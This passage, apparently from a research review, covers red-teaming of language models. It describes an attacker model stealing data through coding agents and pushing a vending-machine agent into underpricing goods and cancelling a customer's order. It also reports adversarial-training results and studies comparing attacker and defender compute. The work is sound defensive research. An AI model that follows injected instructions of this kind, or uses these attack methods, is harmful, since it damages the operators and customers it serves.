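GPT-Red also did well outside simple tests. On ten tasks that involved stealing data through a coding agent, GPT-5.5 kept up with GPT-Red on the easy ones but stopped making progress on the harder ones, where GPT-Red continued to advance. GPT-Red also practiced on a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then got the real agent to cut a price to $0.50, order an expensive item and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

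OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. The table shows how GPT-5.6 did on attacks that were not in its training.

| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, plus types of task left out of training | Resisted more than 50%, and up to 89%, depending on the test |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the competition scenarios | Under 4% succeeded |
| Attacks that people wrote for the competition | None succeeded |
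| Attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning | 4.1% succeeded, compared with 94.8% on GPT-5.1 |

For the first test, the researchers trained GPT-5.6 on the less successful half of a set of attacks, leaving out coding tasks, and tested it on the more successful half. The improvement carried over to stronger attacks and unfamiliar tasks, though a large share of attacks still worked in some of these tests. OpenAI reports no loss in the model's normal abilities.

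The other results are harder to interpret. The human attacks were a fixed set written for earlier models, and fixed attacks can make a defense look much better than it is. GPT-Red had finished training before GPT-5.6 existed, so its low success rate doesn't show how an attacker trained against GPT-5.6 would do. During self-play, the attacker's success rate repeatedly fell as a defender adapted, then rose again when the attacker found a new strategy. A token search with access to the weights might also find weaknesses that GPT-Red misses, as it did with Shilov and colleagues' attention gates.

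In addition to its work on GPT-Red, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours, measured in A100 equivalents, to search for universal jailbreaks (prompts that work for many harmful requests) for the release of GPT-5.6. R2D2 took 128 GPU hours, so OpenAI's search used over 5,000 times as many. The compute needed for strong attacks limits academic researchers far more than it limits the largest developers.

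### Whether attackers or defenders gain more from extra compute

Howe and colleagues measured how the computation needed to attack a model grows with the computation used to defend it. They trained classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters on tasks such as detecting spam, then gave each one increasing amounts of adversarial training against GCG. For each amount, they estimated how much computation an attacker needed for a 2% success rate.

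At every model size, the compute an attacker needed grew more slowly than the compute the defender used. If it grew with the square root of the defender's compute, for example, a defender who used four times as much would force the attacker to use only twice as much. Comparing total compute instead of growth rates can give quite a different picture, since a defender trains a model once while an attacker needs compute for every input.

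The attackers' advantage shrank as the models got larger. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would eventually take more compute than defending it. They add that training with attacks that use less compute, such as those on embeddings, might shift the balance toward defenders. But models trained against suffixes gained little protection when the attacker put the optimized tokens at the start of the prompt, whatever the size of the model.

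A newer analysis of the same data, Canale's *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), is more encouraging for defenders. It estimates that the computation needed to push attack success below 10% grows as $N^{0.60}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. A model ten times as large would need about four times as much adversarial training, with a plausible range of 2.6 to 6 times. The computation for initial training grows at least tenfold, so adversarial training would take up a shrinking share of the total. The estimate holds the target fixed and doesn't account for attackers who also use more computation. Canale doesn't claim that it applies to current frontier models.

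Defenders can also let the model use more computation while it answers. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested models that accept images and found that this helps mainly when the attacked inputs resemble the model's training data. The extra computation is therefore more useful after adversarial training than as a replacement for it.

These trends also depend on the attack. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measured how much computation it took to break Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. Going from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters gave strong protection against GCG, but the larger model was nearly as vulnerable as the smaller one to a set of jailbreaks that needed little computation. If GCG took too much computation, an attacker could use those instead.
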